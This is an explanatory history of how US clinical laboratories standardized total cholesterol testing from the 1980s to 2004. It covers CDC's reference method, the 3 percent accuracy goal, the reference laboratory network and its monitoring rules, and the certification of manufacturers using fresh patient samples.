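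CDC's scale also depends on a particular way of doing a manual procedure, including how that procedure responds to substances other than cholesterol. The Swedish and Canadian results suggest that a laboratory abroad could reproduce NIST's scale with pure cholesterol, a good balance and a mass spectrometer. To reproduce CDC's scale, it would have to copy the Abell–Kendall procedure closely and compare its results with CDC's, which is a serious disadvantage for an international standard. NIST now certifies the cholesterol in its frozen serum by isotope dilution, with measurements from both its own laboratory and CDC's.

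In 1991, though, keeping the old scale was the better choice. The offset was small, its main cause was known, and anyone who needed a value on NIST's scale could calculate it. Changing the scale would have affected every laboratory and doctor in the country for a gain that few patients would have noticed. CDC still needed the definitive method to know how large the offset was and whether it was drifting. CDC later set up its own isotope dilution method, and its *Total Cholesterol (TC) Certification Protocol Using TC-IDMS RMP* (2022) allows comparison with either method.

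## 1985 to 1992: the national program sets a three percent limit

Patients benefited from CDC's scale only if ordinary laboratories stayed close to it, and until the late 1980s nobody had told them how close they had to be. An expert panel then set a limit of 3 percent on their bias, to be met by 1992.

### Why accuracy became a national concern

The Lipid Research Clinics trial, whose results came out in 1984, followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for 7.4 years. GAO reports that 7 percent of the men who took cholestyramine had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, compared with 8.6 percent of those who took a placebo. The drug therefore cut the risk by about a fifth and spared roughly one man in 60. Also in 1984, the National Institutes of Health brought together experts who weighed the trial alongside population, animal and metabolic studies. They concluded that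 lowering high cholesterol reduces the risk of heart disease and recommended the education program that began in 1985.

The men in the trial had an average cholesterol of 280 mg/dL. A laboratory that read 10 percent too low would still have reported 252 for a man at that average, well inside the high category. The new program applied to every adult, and the average adult had about 205 mg/dL. Errors that hardly mattered in choosing men for the trial could now determine whether a healthy person received treatment.

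The uniform cutpoints also made laboratories' biases matter more. When a laboratory sets a normal range using its own instrument, a bias shifts both the range and the patient's result in the same direction, so the two errors partly cancel. A national cutpoint of 240 doesn't shift with a laboratory's bias, so the error in the patient's result is no longer offset.

Meanwhile, more people were having their cholesterol tested. *The impact of office cholesterol testing* (1991) cites a 1988 survey in which half of respondents said they had had their cholesterol measured, but only 13 percent knew their level. By 1991, according to GAO, 64 percent of people in the median state had been tested within the past five years. Critical press articles in 1987 drew attention to unreliable results. The program advised people at low risk to wait up to five years before another test, and Leech pointed out that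 someone wrongly placed in the desirable class might not learn of the risk until then.

### Forty years of laboratory surveys

The best evidence on how much laboratories disagreed came from surveys in which many of them measured the same material. GAO's figures, which it links to the College of American Pathologists' surveys, give the CV between laboratories as far back as 1949.

| Year | 1949 | 1969 | 1980 | 1983 | 1986 | 1990 |
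|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV between laboratories | 23.7% | 18.5% | 11.1% | 6.4% | 6.2% | 5.5–7.2% |

For a sample with a mean result of 200 mg/dL, the standard deviation was about 47 mg/dL in 1949 and 12 in 1986. If the results followed a bell curve, about a third of the laboratories in 1949 were more than 47 mg/dL from the mean. The standard deviation fell most steeply between 1980 and 1983, before the education program existed, and did not clearly improve after that.

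These figures measure scatter, so they cannot show whether laboratories were right on average. The surveys also used processed material, which some instruments read differently from fresh serum. Two instruments that agreed on patients' samples could therefore disagree on the survey sample, and part of the remaining 6 percent may have come from the material. Most participating laboratories were in hospitals, and GAO noted that smaller laboratories generally did not use the College's service.

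A second set of figures makes it possible to estimate how far apart the laboratories' biases were. When each laboratory measured the same material repeatedly over a long period, its own results had a CV of 4.1 percent in 1975 and 3.5 percent in 1985. The scatter between laboratories combines this internal scatter with the differences in their biases. Subtracting the squares gives the part due to bias:

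√(6.2² − 3.5²) = 5.1 percent

If the biases followed a bell curve centred on the correct value, about 44 percent of laboratories were within 3 percent of that value in the mid-1980s, and about two-thirds were within 5 percent. These are rough estimates. The true shares for patients' samples would have been higher if the processed material caused some of the spread, and lower if the average laboratory was biased.

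### The panel's two reports

While the National Cholesterol Education Program's treatment panel was choosing the cutpoints, its Laboratory Standardization Panel was examining the tests. The program's coordinating committee approved the *Executive summary* (1988) of the laboratory panel's findings on 5 October 1987, the same month the treatment panel announced its cutpoints. The program's full report, *Current status of blood cholesterol measurement in clinical laboratories* (1988), followed in January. The laboratory panel wrote in the introduction that "considerable inaccuracy in cholesterol testing exists."

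The panel set its limits in two stages. *Testing Cholesterol Accuracy* (Koch, Hassemer and colleagues, 1988) gave the limits then in force as 5 percent for bias and 5 percent for imprecision, both measured against the Abell–Kendall method, with a goal of 3 percent each by 1992. GAO gave the same two stages as limits on total error, 14.2 percent at first and 8.9 percent later. The usual formula gives 8.9 for the final limits but 14.8 for the interim ones, so the 14.2 must come from a different calculation or a mistake. With a total error of 14.2 percent, a single laboratory result for a sample at 240 mg/dL could be anywhere from 206 to 274.

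The panel's second report, in 1990, explained in more detail how laboratories could reach the goal. It advised them to use only test systems whose calibration was linked to the National Reference System for Cholesterol, join an outside testing program, compare their results with other laboratories' and run control samples. It also noted the need for better reference materials. Myers and colleagues considered the numerical limits especially important because they gave laboratories their first specific criteria for judging their cholesterol results.

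### What a 3 percent bias does to a population

To see how much a small bias can matter, suppose that adults' true cholesterol levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 205 mg/dL, about the average GAO reported, and an assumed standard deviation of 40. Suppose also that every laboratory has the same bias and no scatter. A laboratory that reads 3 percent too high in effect lowers the cutpoint to 233, so it puts adults with true levels above 233 in the high class.

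| Bias of every laboratory | True level reported as 240 | Adults classed as high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 253 | 12% |
| 3% too low | 247 | 14% |
| None | 240 | 19% |
| 3% too high | 233 | 24% |
| 5% too high | 229 | 28% |

GAO's estimate that 52 million people made up 29 percent of American adults implies an adult population of about 180 million. An upward bias of 3 percent would therefore classify about 9 million more people as high, and a 5 percent bias would add nearly 16 million. The effect is large because many people have cholesterol levels within a few mg/dL of the cutpoint.

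In practice, bias varied between laboratories. If half read 3 percent too high and the other half 3 percent too low, the share of adults in the high class would still be 19 percent, so national statistics would look correct. But about 5 percent of adults would be in the wrong class, roughly half of them wrongly placed above the cutpoint and half below it.

Scatter affects the total much less. With no bias, a laboratory CV of 3 percent and ordinary biological variation would raise the share from 19 to about 20 percent on a single test, but would still misclassify many individuals.

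The count also depends on how misclassification is defined. Caudill, Cooper and colleagues (1998), in *Assessment of current National Cholesterol Education Program guidelines*, used a stricter definition, under which the true level had to be desirable and the reported one in the high-risk range, or the reverse. This requires a much larger error. If a person's true average is 199 mg/dL, just inside the desirable class, and the laboratory has an upward bias of 5 percent and a CV of 5 percent, the chance that a single test reads 240 or more is about 3 percent, given ordinary biological variation. With bias and CV both at 3 percent, the chance is about 0.6 percent. The tighter limits made the worst errors rare, but test results could still put many people on the wrong side of a single cutpoint.

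### Why 3 percent?

Koch and colleagues argued that cholesterol tests had to be as accurate and precise "as is medically necessary." That standard alone does not set a numerical limit, and Myers and colleagues at CDC quoted the 3 percent limits without deriving them.

The 3 percent limit on imprecision is easy to defend. Chemists often use the rule that a laboratory's scatter should be no more than half the patient's own variation, which is about 6.1 percent for cholesterol. A laboratory CV of 3 percent raises the combined scatter to only 6.8 percent, while a CV of 5 percent would raise it to 7.9 percent. Reducing the laboratory CV much below 3 percent would benefit patients little, because most of the remaining scatter would come from the patients' own variation.

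Bias has no such natural limit. In the model above, each percent of upward bias adds about 1.7 percent of adults to the high class, so reducing bias from 2 to 1 percent helps as much as reducing it from 5 to 4. Medical need alone would therefore favour the smallest bias that laboratories could achieve. Patients needed accurate results in 1988 as much as in 1992, so the panel's interim limit of 5 percent suggests that it also considered what laboratories could manage. The 3 percent limit was most plausibly a compromise, strict enough to remove the worst errors and close enough to existing performance for laboratories to attempt it.

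### Doubts about the limit

Some evidence from the time suggested that small laboratories would struggle. In October 1988, researchers mailed a sample with a known cholesterol value to 131 family practice offices that tested cholesterol, according to *Factors related to accuracy in office cholesterol* (1991). Of the 122 that replied, 80 percent were within 10 percent of the correct value and 93 percent were within 15 percent. The program's goals for total error called for 95 percent of results to fall within a set limit. The offices came close to meeting the interim goal but were far from meeting the final one. Offices were more accurate if they ran more than 25 laboratory tests a day, ran daily controls or took part in proficiency testing.

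A single mailed sample can't separate an office's bias from its scatter, and a processed sample could have made some instruments look worse than they were. But small desk-top analysers also had trouble under controlled conditions. In a comparison of five models described by GAO, two had biases below 2 percent and three had biases of 5.2 to 10.4 percent. The program held desk-top analysers to the same limits as large hospital machines. The 2025 review *Can we trust published evidence on point-of-care tests for cholesterol?* applied the program's limits to portable devices and found that they can still fall short. Of the four devices with published CVs, two met the limit for total cholesterol.

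Even a well-run laboratory would have struggled to confirm that it met the goal. Bowers, Onerowski and Myers described a program in central Virginia that used fresh, never-frozen serum in *Regional interlaboratory standardization of determinations of cholesterol*. With a CV of 3 percent between laboratories, they needed at least 23 samples to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a 3 percent bias. After recalibration, all 12 laboratories had an average bias of 5 percent or less. This met the interim limit and suggests that much of the original error came from calibration, which a laboratory or manufacturer can correct.

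In 1994, GAO wrote that without an overall evaluation of instruments and laboratories, nobody could know whether laboratories had met the national goals or could meet them. Federal rules for proficiency tests were slightly looser than the panel's goal, allowing results within 10 percent of the target.

GAO also suggested that a single limit for all cholesterol levels might be too simple. A 5 percent error at 350 mg/dL leaves the patient in the high class, but the same error at 235 can change the class. This is a reasonable argument for checking instruments most carefully near the cutpoints of 200 and 240. It is a weaker argument for a looser limit elsewhere, because doctors also use the results to follow treatment, and a patient who starts at 350 may later approach a cutpoint.

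Other critics questioned the testing itself. *The impact of office cholesterol testing* notes that some American doctors challenged the program's recommendations, and that experts in Canada and the United Kingdom advised testing fewer people. Better calibration could not settle that dispute because it was about who would benefit from knowing their cholesterol level.

### Ninety percent of laboratories, through their manufacturers

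The US Public Health Service included laboratory accuracy in Healthy People 2000, its list of national health objectives for the decade. According to CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Measurements Traceable to the National Reference System for Cholesterol*, the objective was for at least 90 percent of clinical laboratories to meet the recommended accuracy standard for total cholesterol by 2000. Another objective was to increase testing, so that 75 percent of adults would have had a cholesterol test within the previous five years.

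Progress towards the 90 percent goal was hard to measure because GAO could not find out how many laboratories tested cholesterol. A large random sample of laboratories could have provided an estimate, but the existing surveys covered mostly hospitals that had chosen to take part.

Reference laboratories could not feasibly check every testing site directly. Myers and colleagues put the number of American sites at 157,000. If each had needed the 23 fresh samples that Bowers and colleagues recommended, reference laboratories would have had to analyse 3.6 million samples by the slow Abell–Kendall method. Even if only a tenth of the sites had tested cholesterol, the total would have been about 360,000.

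The panel therefore agreed that standardization would work best through the manufacturers of instruments and reagents, as CDC later explained. There were only a few dozen manufacturers, and a company could remove the same bias from hundreds of laboratories by correcting the value of one calibrator.

Leech argued that companies had weak incentives to share information about how their methods compared, and that laboratories found this information expensive to verify. An outside reference gave companies and laboratories a common test of accuracy.

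But manufacturers could not do the whole task. A well-calibrated instrument still gives scattered results if its operators neglect it, and CDC left imprecision to each laboratory's quality control. Someone also had to compare the manufacturers' tests with the Abell–Kendall method, which was more work than CDC's laboratory could handle.

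## 1989 to 2000: laboratories that copy the CDC method

CDC had one laboratory that ran the Abell–Kendall method as a reference, and one analyst, Charlene Griffin, was responsible for the method there for more than 20 years. The laboratory already had to assign values to CDC's serum pools, which took 48 measurements per pool. Comparing a manufacturer's test with the reference method meant measuring samples from 40 patients twice each, which usually takes three to four weeks, according to CDC's 2004 protocol for manufacturers. At that rate, a laboratory that handled one manufacturer at a time would have needed about three years to check all 45 manufacturers once, and it could never have checked every testing site, because there were more than 150,000.

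In 1989 CDC set up the Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network, which began with nine American laboratories. Myers and colleagues wrote that the goal was to "clone" the reference method, so that manufacturers could get the same result from any member laboratory as they would from CDC.

### The members

All nine laboratories had used the method before, either in the study that tested whether other laboratories could reproduce it or in the Lipid Research Clinics. CDC's 1994 list of American members included state health laboratories in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and New York, several universities, the Cleveland Clinic and a federal nutrition centre in Boston.

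Laboratories abroad soon wanted to join the network. CDC accepted one only if its government or a national professional society had promised in writing to recognize and support it as a reference laboratory. The Osaka laboratory became a full member in 1992 (Nakamura 2004, *Improvement in Japanese Clinical Laboratory Measurements of Total Cholesterol and HDL-cholesterol*). By 1994, laboratories in Glasgow, Vancouver and Rotterdam had also joined.

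By 2000, five American laboratories had left the network and one had joined, leaving five in the United States. Six more were abroad. Myers and colleagues give no reasons for the departures, but they mention the "substantial commitment" that the work required from each member's institution. Demand from clinical laboratories was low. GAO reported that 170 of them applied to the network for a certificate in 1991 and 167 in 1992, or about one in 900 of those registered with the government each year.

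### Learning the procedure

A member had to reproduce CDC's results, including the roughly 1.5 percent by which they exceeded the definitive method's. A laboratory with a perfect isotope dilution method would therefore have failed the network's later 1 percent limit on bias. The simplest way to match CDC's results was to follow CDC's procedure.

Laboratories needed more than a written description to copy the method, as Boerma had warned. *Global Standardization of Lipid/Lipoprotein Testing* describes the method as highly dependent on the technician's skill. CDC trained members' staff on site, held meetings and conference calls, and audited how each laboratory carried out the steps. Instruments had to meet the procedure's specifications, and a member could use different equipment only if it performed as well as CDC's.

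Each laboratory also had to pass the first two parts of the Lipid Standardization Program, CDC's older scheme for research laboratories. It then had to meet, and keep meeting, the network's much tighter limits.

### Shared control samples

A laboratory normally includes a control serum in every run to check whether its method is working as usual. Until 1992 each member chose its own control serum. Members could tell when their own results had changed, but nobody could compare control results across members. The Lipid Research Clinics had learned over ten years that close agreement required shared controls, so in 1992 CDC began sending every member the same two frozen serums. One contained 155 to 180 mg/dL of cholesterol and the other 260 to 280, with the cutpoints of 200 and 240 between them.

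From May 1998 to November 1999, ten member laboratories each measured one of the low controls in 50 runs. Their averages ranged from 156.8 to 157.7 mg/dL, a spread of less than 0.6 percent, and their CVs ranged from 0.22 to 0.68 percent.

Each laboratory calculated control limits from its own past runs, but CDC also set outer limits for the whole network. For this serum, those outer limits were about 155.0 and 159.3 mg/dL, and a member had to reject any run whose control average fell outside them. At three of the ten laboratories, results varied enough that the laboratory's own limits extended beyond the network's. In the experience of Myers and colleagues, such laboratories were more likely to fail the monthly checks, so the controls gave some early warning.

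The controls also helped locate faults. In one laboratory, nearly all the scatter arose within runs, which suggests uneven handling of individual samples. In another, most of it arose between runs, which suggests that something changed from day to day, such as the reagent.

### Monthly blind samples

Control results are weaker evidence of accuracy because the staff know what value to expect. So every month members also measured three serums whose values they did not know, one each with low, medium and high cholesterol. At first they measured each serum twice in each of four runs. In 1995 CDC reduced the number of runs to two.

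Most of these serums came from pools that CDC staff made by combining serum from human donors. They added nothing to the serum, filtered it and stored it at −60 °C or below, where a pool lasted about two years. From 1991 to 1998, the members took turns preparing every third month's samples from fresher serum, which had been frozen for no more than three or four months.

CDC always set the target values. For its own pools it used its usual 48 measurements, but for the fresher serum it used only 16, from four runs. If CDC's results had a CV of 1 percent between runs, this would have raised the random uncertainty in the target value from about 0.3 to 0.5 percent, which is half the bias a member laboratory was allowed. CDC stopped using the fresher serum in 1998, and the next year a contractor, Solomon Park Research Laboratories, took over preparing all the samples.

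Freezing the serum mattered less here than in a check of commercial tests. The members and CDC used the same chemistry, so anything unusual about the serum should have affected both in the same way.

The blind samples had another weakness. Members had to measure them on a set schedule, so staff must have known which samples were CDC's and may have taken extra care with them. The control results, which came from ordinary runs, make it unlikely that any extra care hid a serious problem.

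CDC has since made the checks less frequent. CDC's *Member Certification Status from January 2020 challenge and forward* (2023) gives two evaluations a year.

### Stopping work and returning

Myers and colleagues set out what happened when a member missed the limits for bias or imprecision:

| Monthly results | Consequence |
|---|---|
| One sample outside the limits | CDC issues a caution alert |
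| Two samples outside the limits in the same month | The laboratory stops its reference service at once |
| At least one sample outside the limits in two of three consecutive months | The laboratory stops its reference service at once |
| Poor results for more than three months | CDC advises the laboratory to become inactive until it has performed acceptably for three months |

After stopping, a laboratory first had to find the fault. This involved a review of its control results, a special comparison with CDC on fresh-frozen serum and an intensive audit of its procedure. CDC also sent it six check samples, which it measured twice in each of four runs, for a total of 48 measurements. If the results were not within 1 percent of CDC's values, CDC sent six more samples, and kept doing so until the laboratory improved.

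These rules allowed for occasional misses by chance. In the late 1990s about 3 percent of results missed the bias limit. If those misses had occurred at random, a typical member would have received a caution alert about once a year but would have had to stop work only once in five or six years. A real fault, such as a bad batch of reagent, tends to affect several samples or last more than a month, so it would have triggered the stopping rules much sooner.

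### Why the reference laboratory's bias matters most

Myers and colleagues call the network's first performance limits "arbitrary" and say they were based on past experience with the method. CDC based the first formal limits on what 14 laboratories had achieved in the transferability study. In March 1993 it tightened the limit for bias to 1 percent. The limit for the CV was 2 percent in Myers and colleagues' 2000 description of the network and 1 percent in CDC's 2004 protocol. Members could already meet the 1 percent CV limit, since none of the ten laboratories in the control data had a CV above 0.7 percent.

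CDC made the change in 1993 because the members' results had shown that they could meet a tighter limit, and a simulation had shown why they should. *Certification of cholesterol measurements by the national reference method laboratory network* (1992), by Bennett, Eckfeldt (who ran the member laboratory at the University of Minnesota) and colleagues, modelled how the network certified clinical laboratories. In the model, a clinical laboratory and a reference laboratory each measured part of the same samples, and the comparison determined whether the clinical laboratory met the national goals. The researchers varied the reference laboratory's bias and imprecision and observed how often the decision was wrong. Bias strongly affected how often this happened, and imprecision affected it less.

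Simple arithmetic explains most of this result. To a close approximation:

apparent bias = clinical laboratory's bias − reference laboratory's bias

Suppose a clinical laboratory reads 2.5 percent too high, which is within the national limit of 3 percent. If the reference laboratory reads 1 percent too low, the apparent bias is 3.5 percent and the clinical laboratory fails. A clinical laboratory that reads 3.5 percent too high would pass if it were compared with a reference laboratory that reads 1 percent too high. Measuring more samples would reduce the effect of the reference laboratory's scatter but not its bias. If the errors are independent, the average of 12 measurements with a CV of 2 percent has an uncertainty of about 0.6 percent from scatter.

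Two members at opposite ends of the 1 percent limit would still differ by 2 percent on the same sample. A clinical laboratory close to the national limit could therefore pass or fail depending on which member it chose.

Bennett and colleagues also concluded that the network should pass laboratories with an apparent bias of up to 3.5 percent. With a cutoff of 3 percent, too many good laboratories would fail because of errors in the comparison. However, the higher cutoff also passes some laboratories that miss the national goal. The network later chose a smaller allowance for these errors, 0.3 percent, based on its own monthly results.

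### Results from 1995 to 2000

Myers and colleagues reported 1,530 monthly results from December 1995 to February 2000, each giving one laboratory's bias on one sample relative to CDC's value. The mean bias was 0.01 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percent. Members met the 1 percent limit for bias 97 percent of the time and the 2 percent limit for the CV 99 percent of the time.

The mean is the least informative of these figures, because it would also have been close to zero if half the members had read 2 percent high and the other half 2 percent low. The standard deviation is better evidence because it shows that individual results were close to CDC's. Ninety percent of them were within 0.7 percent, which for a serum at 240 mg/dL means between 238.3 and 241.7. The figures are also consistent with each other, since about 97 percent of results in a normal distribution with this mean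 and standard deviation fall within 1 percent of the target.

The total of 1,530 is exactly what ten laboratories would produce with three samples a month for 51 months. The plot contains 1,509 points, so 21 were apparently missing. Each laboratory contributed at least 146 of a possible 153, so the data leave out any laboratory that joined late or dropped out partway through. If some members left because they struggled to meet the limits, the figures make the network look slightly more accurate than it was. They still cover the laboratories that did most of the network's work in those years, and those laboratories agreed with CDC about three times as closely as the network required of commercial tests.

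### Agreement with CDC, not with the group

CDC chose its own value as the target for each member, rather than the average of all the other members, which would have been much like proficiency testing. Myers and colleagues wrote that accuracy in the network was "not based on group consensus" but on a direct link from each member to CDC.

The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose that CDC's value for a serum is 200 mg/dL, and that nine of ten members share the same error and report 204, while the tenth reports 200. The group average is 203.6, so the nine appear to be only 0.2 percent too high and the tenth appears to be 1.8 percent too low. With a limit of 1 percent, a consensus rule would stop the only laboratory that was right, whereas a rule based on CDC's value would stop the other nine, which are 2 percent too high.

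The network's laboratories could well have picked up the same habits, since they had learned the method from the same teachers and met regularly to discuss it. Agreement among them would therefore have been poor evidence that their measurements still matched CDC's.

The disadvantage of a single target is that every member's accuracy depends on the laboratory that sets it. A sudden error at CDC would have been fairly easy to notice. If CDC had assigned one pool a value 1 percent too high, all ten members would have appeared to read low in the same month, and an error in CDC's value would have been the obvious explanation. A slow drift at CDC would have been harder to detect, because members would have corrected their own results to follow it and the monthly biases would have stayed close to zero. Those biases measured only how closely members agreed with CDC, so detecting a drift at CDC itself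 required a comparison with the definitive method.

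## 1988 to 2004: certifying manufacturers with fresh patient samples

Manufacturers could choose which of the network's laboratories ran the Abell–Kendall method for them. The network based its certification on fresh blood rather than processed serum with an assigned value. Manufacturers already used such serum to set their instruments, but by 1988 there was evidence that this could give patients wrong results.

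### Right on patients, wrong on controls

Koch and colleagues measured patients' serum on four common instruments (the DuPont aca, the Kodak Ektachem, the Hitachi 737 and the Cobas FARA) and compared the results with the Abell–Kendall method. They ran each instrument as its manufacturer instructed. All four measured cholesterol acceptably, and the researchers concluded that such methods could meet the 3 percent goals, four years before the deadline.

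Myers and colleagues, evidently describing the same study, also report that the instruments agreeing with the reference method on patients' samples disagreed with it significantly on control products, calibrators and reference materials. Laboratories relied on these materials to set and check their instruments.

The trouble came from how suppliers made the materials, usually by freeze-drying serum so that it would keep. Laboratories added water before use. Processing can change the sample's matrix, which is everything in it apart from the cholesterol. The processed material may then react differently in a test from fresh patient serum, and the resulting error is called a matrix effect. According to GAO, the size of the error depends on the instrument, the reagent and the material, so the same vial can give a correct result on one instrument and a result several percent off on another. Two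 larger studies published in 1993 found matrix effects on many instruments.

The Abell–Kendall method seems largely unaffected by the serum matrix, probably because the analyst extracts the cholesterol before measuring it. Its offset from mass spectrometry was about the same for fresh, frozen and freeze-dried serum. Enzymatic tests add reagents directly to the serum, so the matrix is still present during the measurement.

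A material is commutable if it behaves as patient samples do when measured by different methods. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, point out that chemists can establish commutability only for particular pairs of methods, not as a universal property of a material. If a field method reads 2 percent above Abell–Kendall on fresh serum, it should also read 2 percent above on a commutable control. If it reads 4 percent below on the control, the control is not commutable for those two methods, although it may be for another pair.

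### How a correctly labelled calibrator causes a bias

Suppose a freeze-dried calibrator contains exactly 200 mg/dL of cholesterol, as measured by Abell–Kendall. In one company's enzymatic test, the calibrator gives 5 percent less signal than fresh serum with the same amount of cholesterol. The company enters 200 as the calibrator's value, so the instrument converts this weak signal to 200 mg/dL. A patient who also has 200 mg/dL produces the full signal, and the instrument reports:

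200 ÷ 0.95 = 210.5 mg/dL

All patients tested with the company's method now get results about 5 percent too high, even though the calibrator's label is correct and the company can document every comparison used to set the labeled value.

A laboratory that used the same vial to check its accuracy would also draw the wrong conclusion. An instrument that was right for patients would read the vial as 190, and the staff would think the instrument was reading 5 percent too low. If they adjusted it to read 200, its patient results would become about 5 percent too high.

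The company can solve the problem by assigning the calibrator a value of 190, so that the test measures fresh serum correctly. Myers and colleagues call such a value a method-specific set point. This value is no longer the amount of cholesterol in the vial, and the company can find it only by comparing its test with the reference method on fresh samples. It applies only to that combination of instrument, reagent and calibrator, so another company's test might require a different value for the same vial.

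Myers and colleagues regarded fresh-sample comparisons as an interim approach until commutable materials became available. CDC helped write C37-A, a specification for making such materials, and the contractor that prepared the network's check samples from 1999 followed it. In 2004, CDC still considered fresh specimens the "only universally reliable" basis for calibration.

### Why the network concentrated on manufacturers

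Running fresh-sample comparisons in every laboratory was impractical, but running them for every test system was manageable. At 40 specimens each, the 166 systems on CDC's 1994 list would have required 6,640 specimens. Manufacturers could reduce that number by running one set of specimens on several systems. GAO noted that some companies sold as many as 11 systems based on the same technology. One set for each of the 45 manufacturers would have required 1,800 specimens.

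A mistake in a calibrator's value would spread to a company's customers as widely as a correction, which made an outside check more important.

### The 2004 protocol

CDC revised the certification procedure for manufacturers in October 2004. Before starting certification, a company had to confirm that its instrument was in peak condition and had a CV of 3 percent or less. Some companies ran the Abell–Kendall method themselves. The network could certify that work, but the companies still had to submit their products for an outside comparison.

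The company then collected fresh blood from at least 40 people. Their cholesterol levels had to be close to this distribution:

| Cholesterol (mg/dL) | Share of specimens | Number out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 120–180 | 20% | 8 |
| 181–220 | 30% | 12 |
| 221–260 | 30% | 12 |
| 261–400 | 20% | 8 |

The two middle bands surround the cutpoints of 200 and 240, so more than half of the specimens tested the instrument at concentrations where a small error was most likely to change a patient's classification.

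The company separated the serum from the red cells within two hours and began testing within two days. When it began testing, it froze a portion of each specimen at −70 °C for the reference laboratory. If a device was meant for fingertip blood, the company also drew blood from a vein of the same person. It tested the fingertip sample and sent serum from the vein sample to the reference laboratory, so any difference between the two kinds of blood counted as part of the device's error.

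The company tested each specimen twice, over 20 runs of two specimens each. It normally recalibrated the instrument before every run, so the result reflected 20 calibrations, any one of which might have been unusually good or bad. CDC also told companies to follow the instructions they gave customers, without in-house modifications.

Every run included a control serum with a cholesterol level between 200 and 240 mg/dL. The scatter of its 20 results gave the system's CV. A matrix effect does little harm here, because a control that always reads 5 percent low can still show how much the readings vary. *Lipid and Lipoprotein Testing in Resource-Limited Laboratories* (Myers, 2003) therefore recommended freeze-dried controls for checking precision but not accuracy. CDC still preferred frozen human serum for certification, because freeze-dried material could make the scatter look larger than it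 was.

The company had to send its results and the values of its calibrators along with the frozen samples. The reference laboratory could not begin measuring until it had the company's results, so the company could not adjust them to match the laboratory's. The laboratory then measured each sample twice by the Abell–Kendall method, over at least three runs.

A second attempt was less strict in this respect because the company already knew the right answers. The network gave it all the reference results, and CDC advised companies to keep extra frozen portions so that they could recalibrate and remeasure the same samples if they failed. The risk of abuse seems small, though, because changing a calibrator's value moves all the results together, so the company could not use it to correct them one by one.

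The fee was $5,000, or $125 for each of the 40 specimens. A company that ran the same specimens on another system paid $125 more for the data analysis. Testing eleven systems would therefore have cost $6,250, not counting the company's own work and the shipping.

### The pass criteria

The reference laboratory checked all 40 specimens for outliers but calculated bias from only 20, one from each run, using the first reading of each. It probably used one specimen per run because two specimens in the same run share a calibration, so the second adds little independent evidence about that calibration.

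| Criterion | Limit |
|---|---|
| r² (how closely the two methods' results follow a straight line) | Above 0.975 |
| Bias at 200 mg/dL, from the fitted line | 3% |
| Bias at 240 mg/dL, from the fitted line | 3% |
| Average bias | 3% |
| Average absolute bias | 3% |
| CV between runs, from the control serum | 3% |
| Z-test of bias | Not significant at the 5% level |
| Outliers between the company's own duplicates | One allowed |
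| Outliers between the company's test and the reference method | None, although the company may drop one sample |

The r² value measures how widely individual results scatter around the line, so it cannot detect a constant bias. The limits at 200 and 240 detect errors that change with concentration. A test that reads high at low concentrations and low at high ones can have a small average bias and still be wrong at a cutpoint.

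Average absolute bias ignores the direction of each error. In this invented example, two systems measure the same four samples:

| Abell–Kendall value (mg/dL) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 166 (+4%) | 168 (+5%) |
| 200 | 208 (+4%) | 190 (−5%) |
| 240 | 250 (+4%) | 252 (+5%) |
| 300 | 312 (+4%) | 285 (−5%) |
| **Average bias** | **+4%** | **0%** |
| **Average absolute bias** | **4%** | **5%** |

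System B has an average bias of zero because its errors cancel, but every patient's result is wrong by 5 percent. System B therefore fails the limit on average absolute bias. System A would fail too, because the average absolute bias can never be smaller than the average bias. The company still needs the average bias to decide how to correct a system. It can correct System A by lowering the calibrator's value by about 4 percent, but no new calibrator value would help System B, whose errors must come from the individual samples or from scatter in the instrument.

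The limit on average absolute bias also makes certification stricter than the national goals for bias and imprecision. Suppose a system's bias and CV are both 3 percent. If its errors follow a bell curve, its average absolute bias will be about 3.5 percent, and it will fail more often than not. At that CV, its bias must be about 2.2 percent or less to keep its expected average absolute bias within 3 percent.

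A sample counts as an outlier only if its difference from the reference method is more than four times the average difference, both in mg/dL and in percent. If a company's test differs from the reference method by 2 percent on average, a sample can differ by up to 8 percent without being an outlier. A less accurate test has a larger average difference, so its samples can differ by more before they count as outliers.

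CDC let a system's measured bias reach 3.3 percent, rather than 3 percent, to allow for the reference laboratory's own bias. It chose the extra 0.3 percent because half of the network's monthly results from 1995 to 2000 were within 0.3 percent of CDC's value. The other half differed by more, so whether a system near the limit passed could still depend on which laboratory measured its samples.

The Z-test checks whether a system's bias differs significantly from the 3 percent goal. An ordinary significance test would use the system's own scatter, which would penalize precise instruments. Suppose two systems both have a measured bias of 3.3 percent on 20 samples. If one has a CV of 0.5 percent, its average has an uncertainty of about 0.1 percent, so the extra 0.3 percent is significant and the system would fail. If the other has a CV of 3 percent, the uncertainty is about 0.7 percent, so the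 same excess could easily be chance and the less precise system would pass.

CDC avoided this by assuming a CV of 3 percent for every system. It treated a result significant at the 10 percent level as a warning and one significant at the 5 percent level as a failure.

A system that passed received a Certificate of Traceability showing its bias, CV and total error. The certificate applied to one combination of instrument model, reagent lot and calibrator lot, and expired after two years.

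### One sample followed down the chain

Suppose a patient's serum contains 200 mg/dL of cholesterol by mass spectrometry. The table shows what each later measurement could give.

| Measurement | Possible difference | Result (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's mass spectrometry | None, by definition | 200 |
| CDC's Abell–Kendall method | About 1.6% above NIST | 203 |
| A network laboratory | Within 1% of CDC | 201–205 |
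| A certified system, average of many readings | Within 3% of CDC | 197–209 |
| A certified system, single reading | Within 8.9% of CDC | 185–221 |

The last step is the widest because of scatter, which certification limits but which also depends on how well each laboratory runs its instrument. The fourth row is the range that calibration controls. It could be slightly wider than the table shows, because the network's errors can add to the system's. If the reference laboratory erred by its 1 percent limit and the system by its full 3.3 percent in the same direction, the system's average could be anywhere from 195 to 212.

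Certification reduced the disagreement between instruments but did not eliminate it. This patient's cholesterol is 203 on CDC's scale, which is borderline high, but a certified system at the low end of the fourth row would report a desirable level.

### Calibration, not robustness

CDC wrote that the protocol "is designed to verify the calibration, not the robustness" of a test. Companies had to leave out samples with substances known to interfere, such as samples from jaundiced patients, samples with burst red cells, and samples with more than 300 mg/dL of triglycerides, another blood fat. They also left out any kind of sample that their own instructions told customers not to test.

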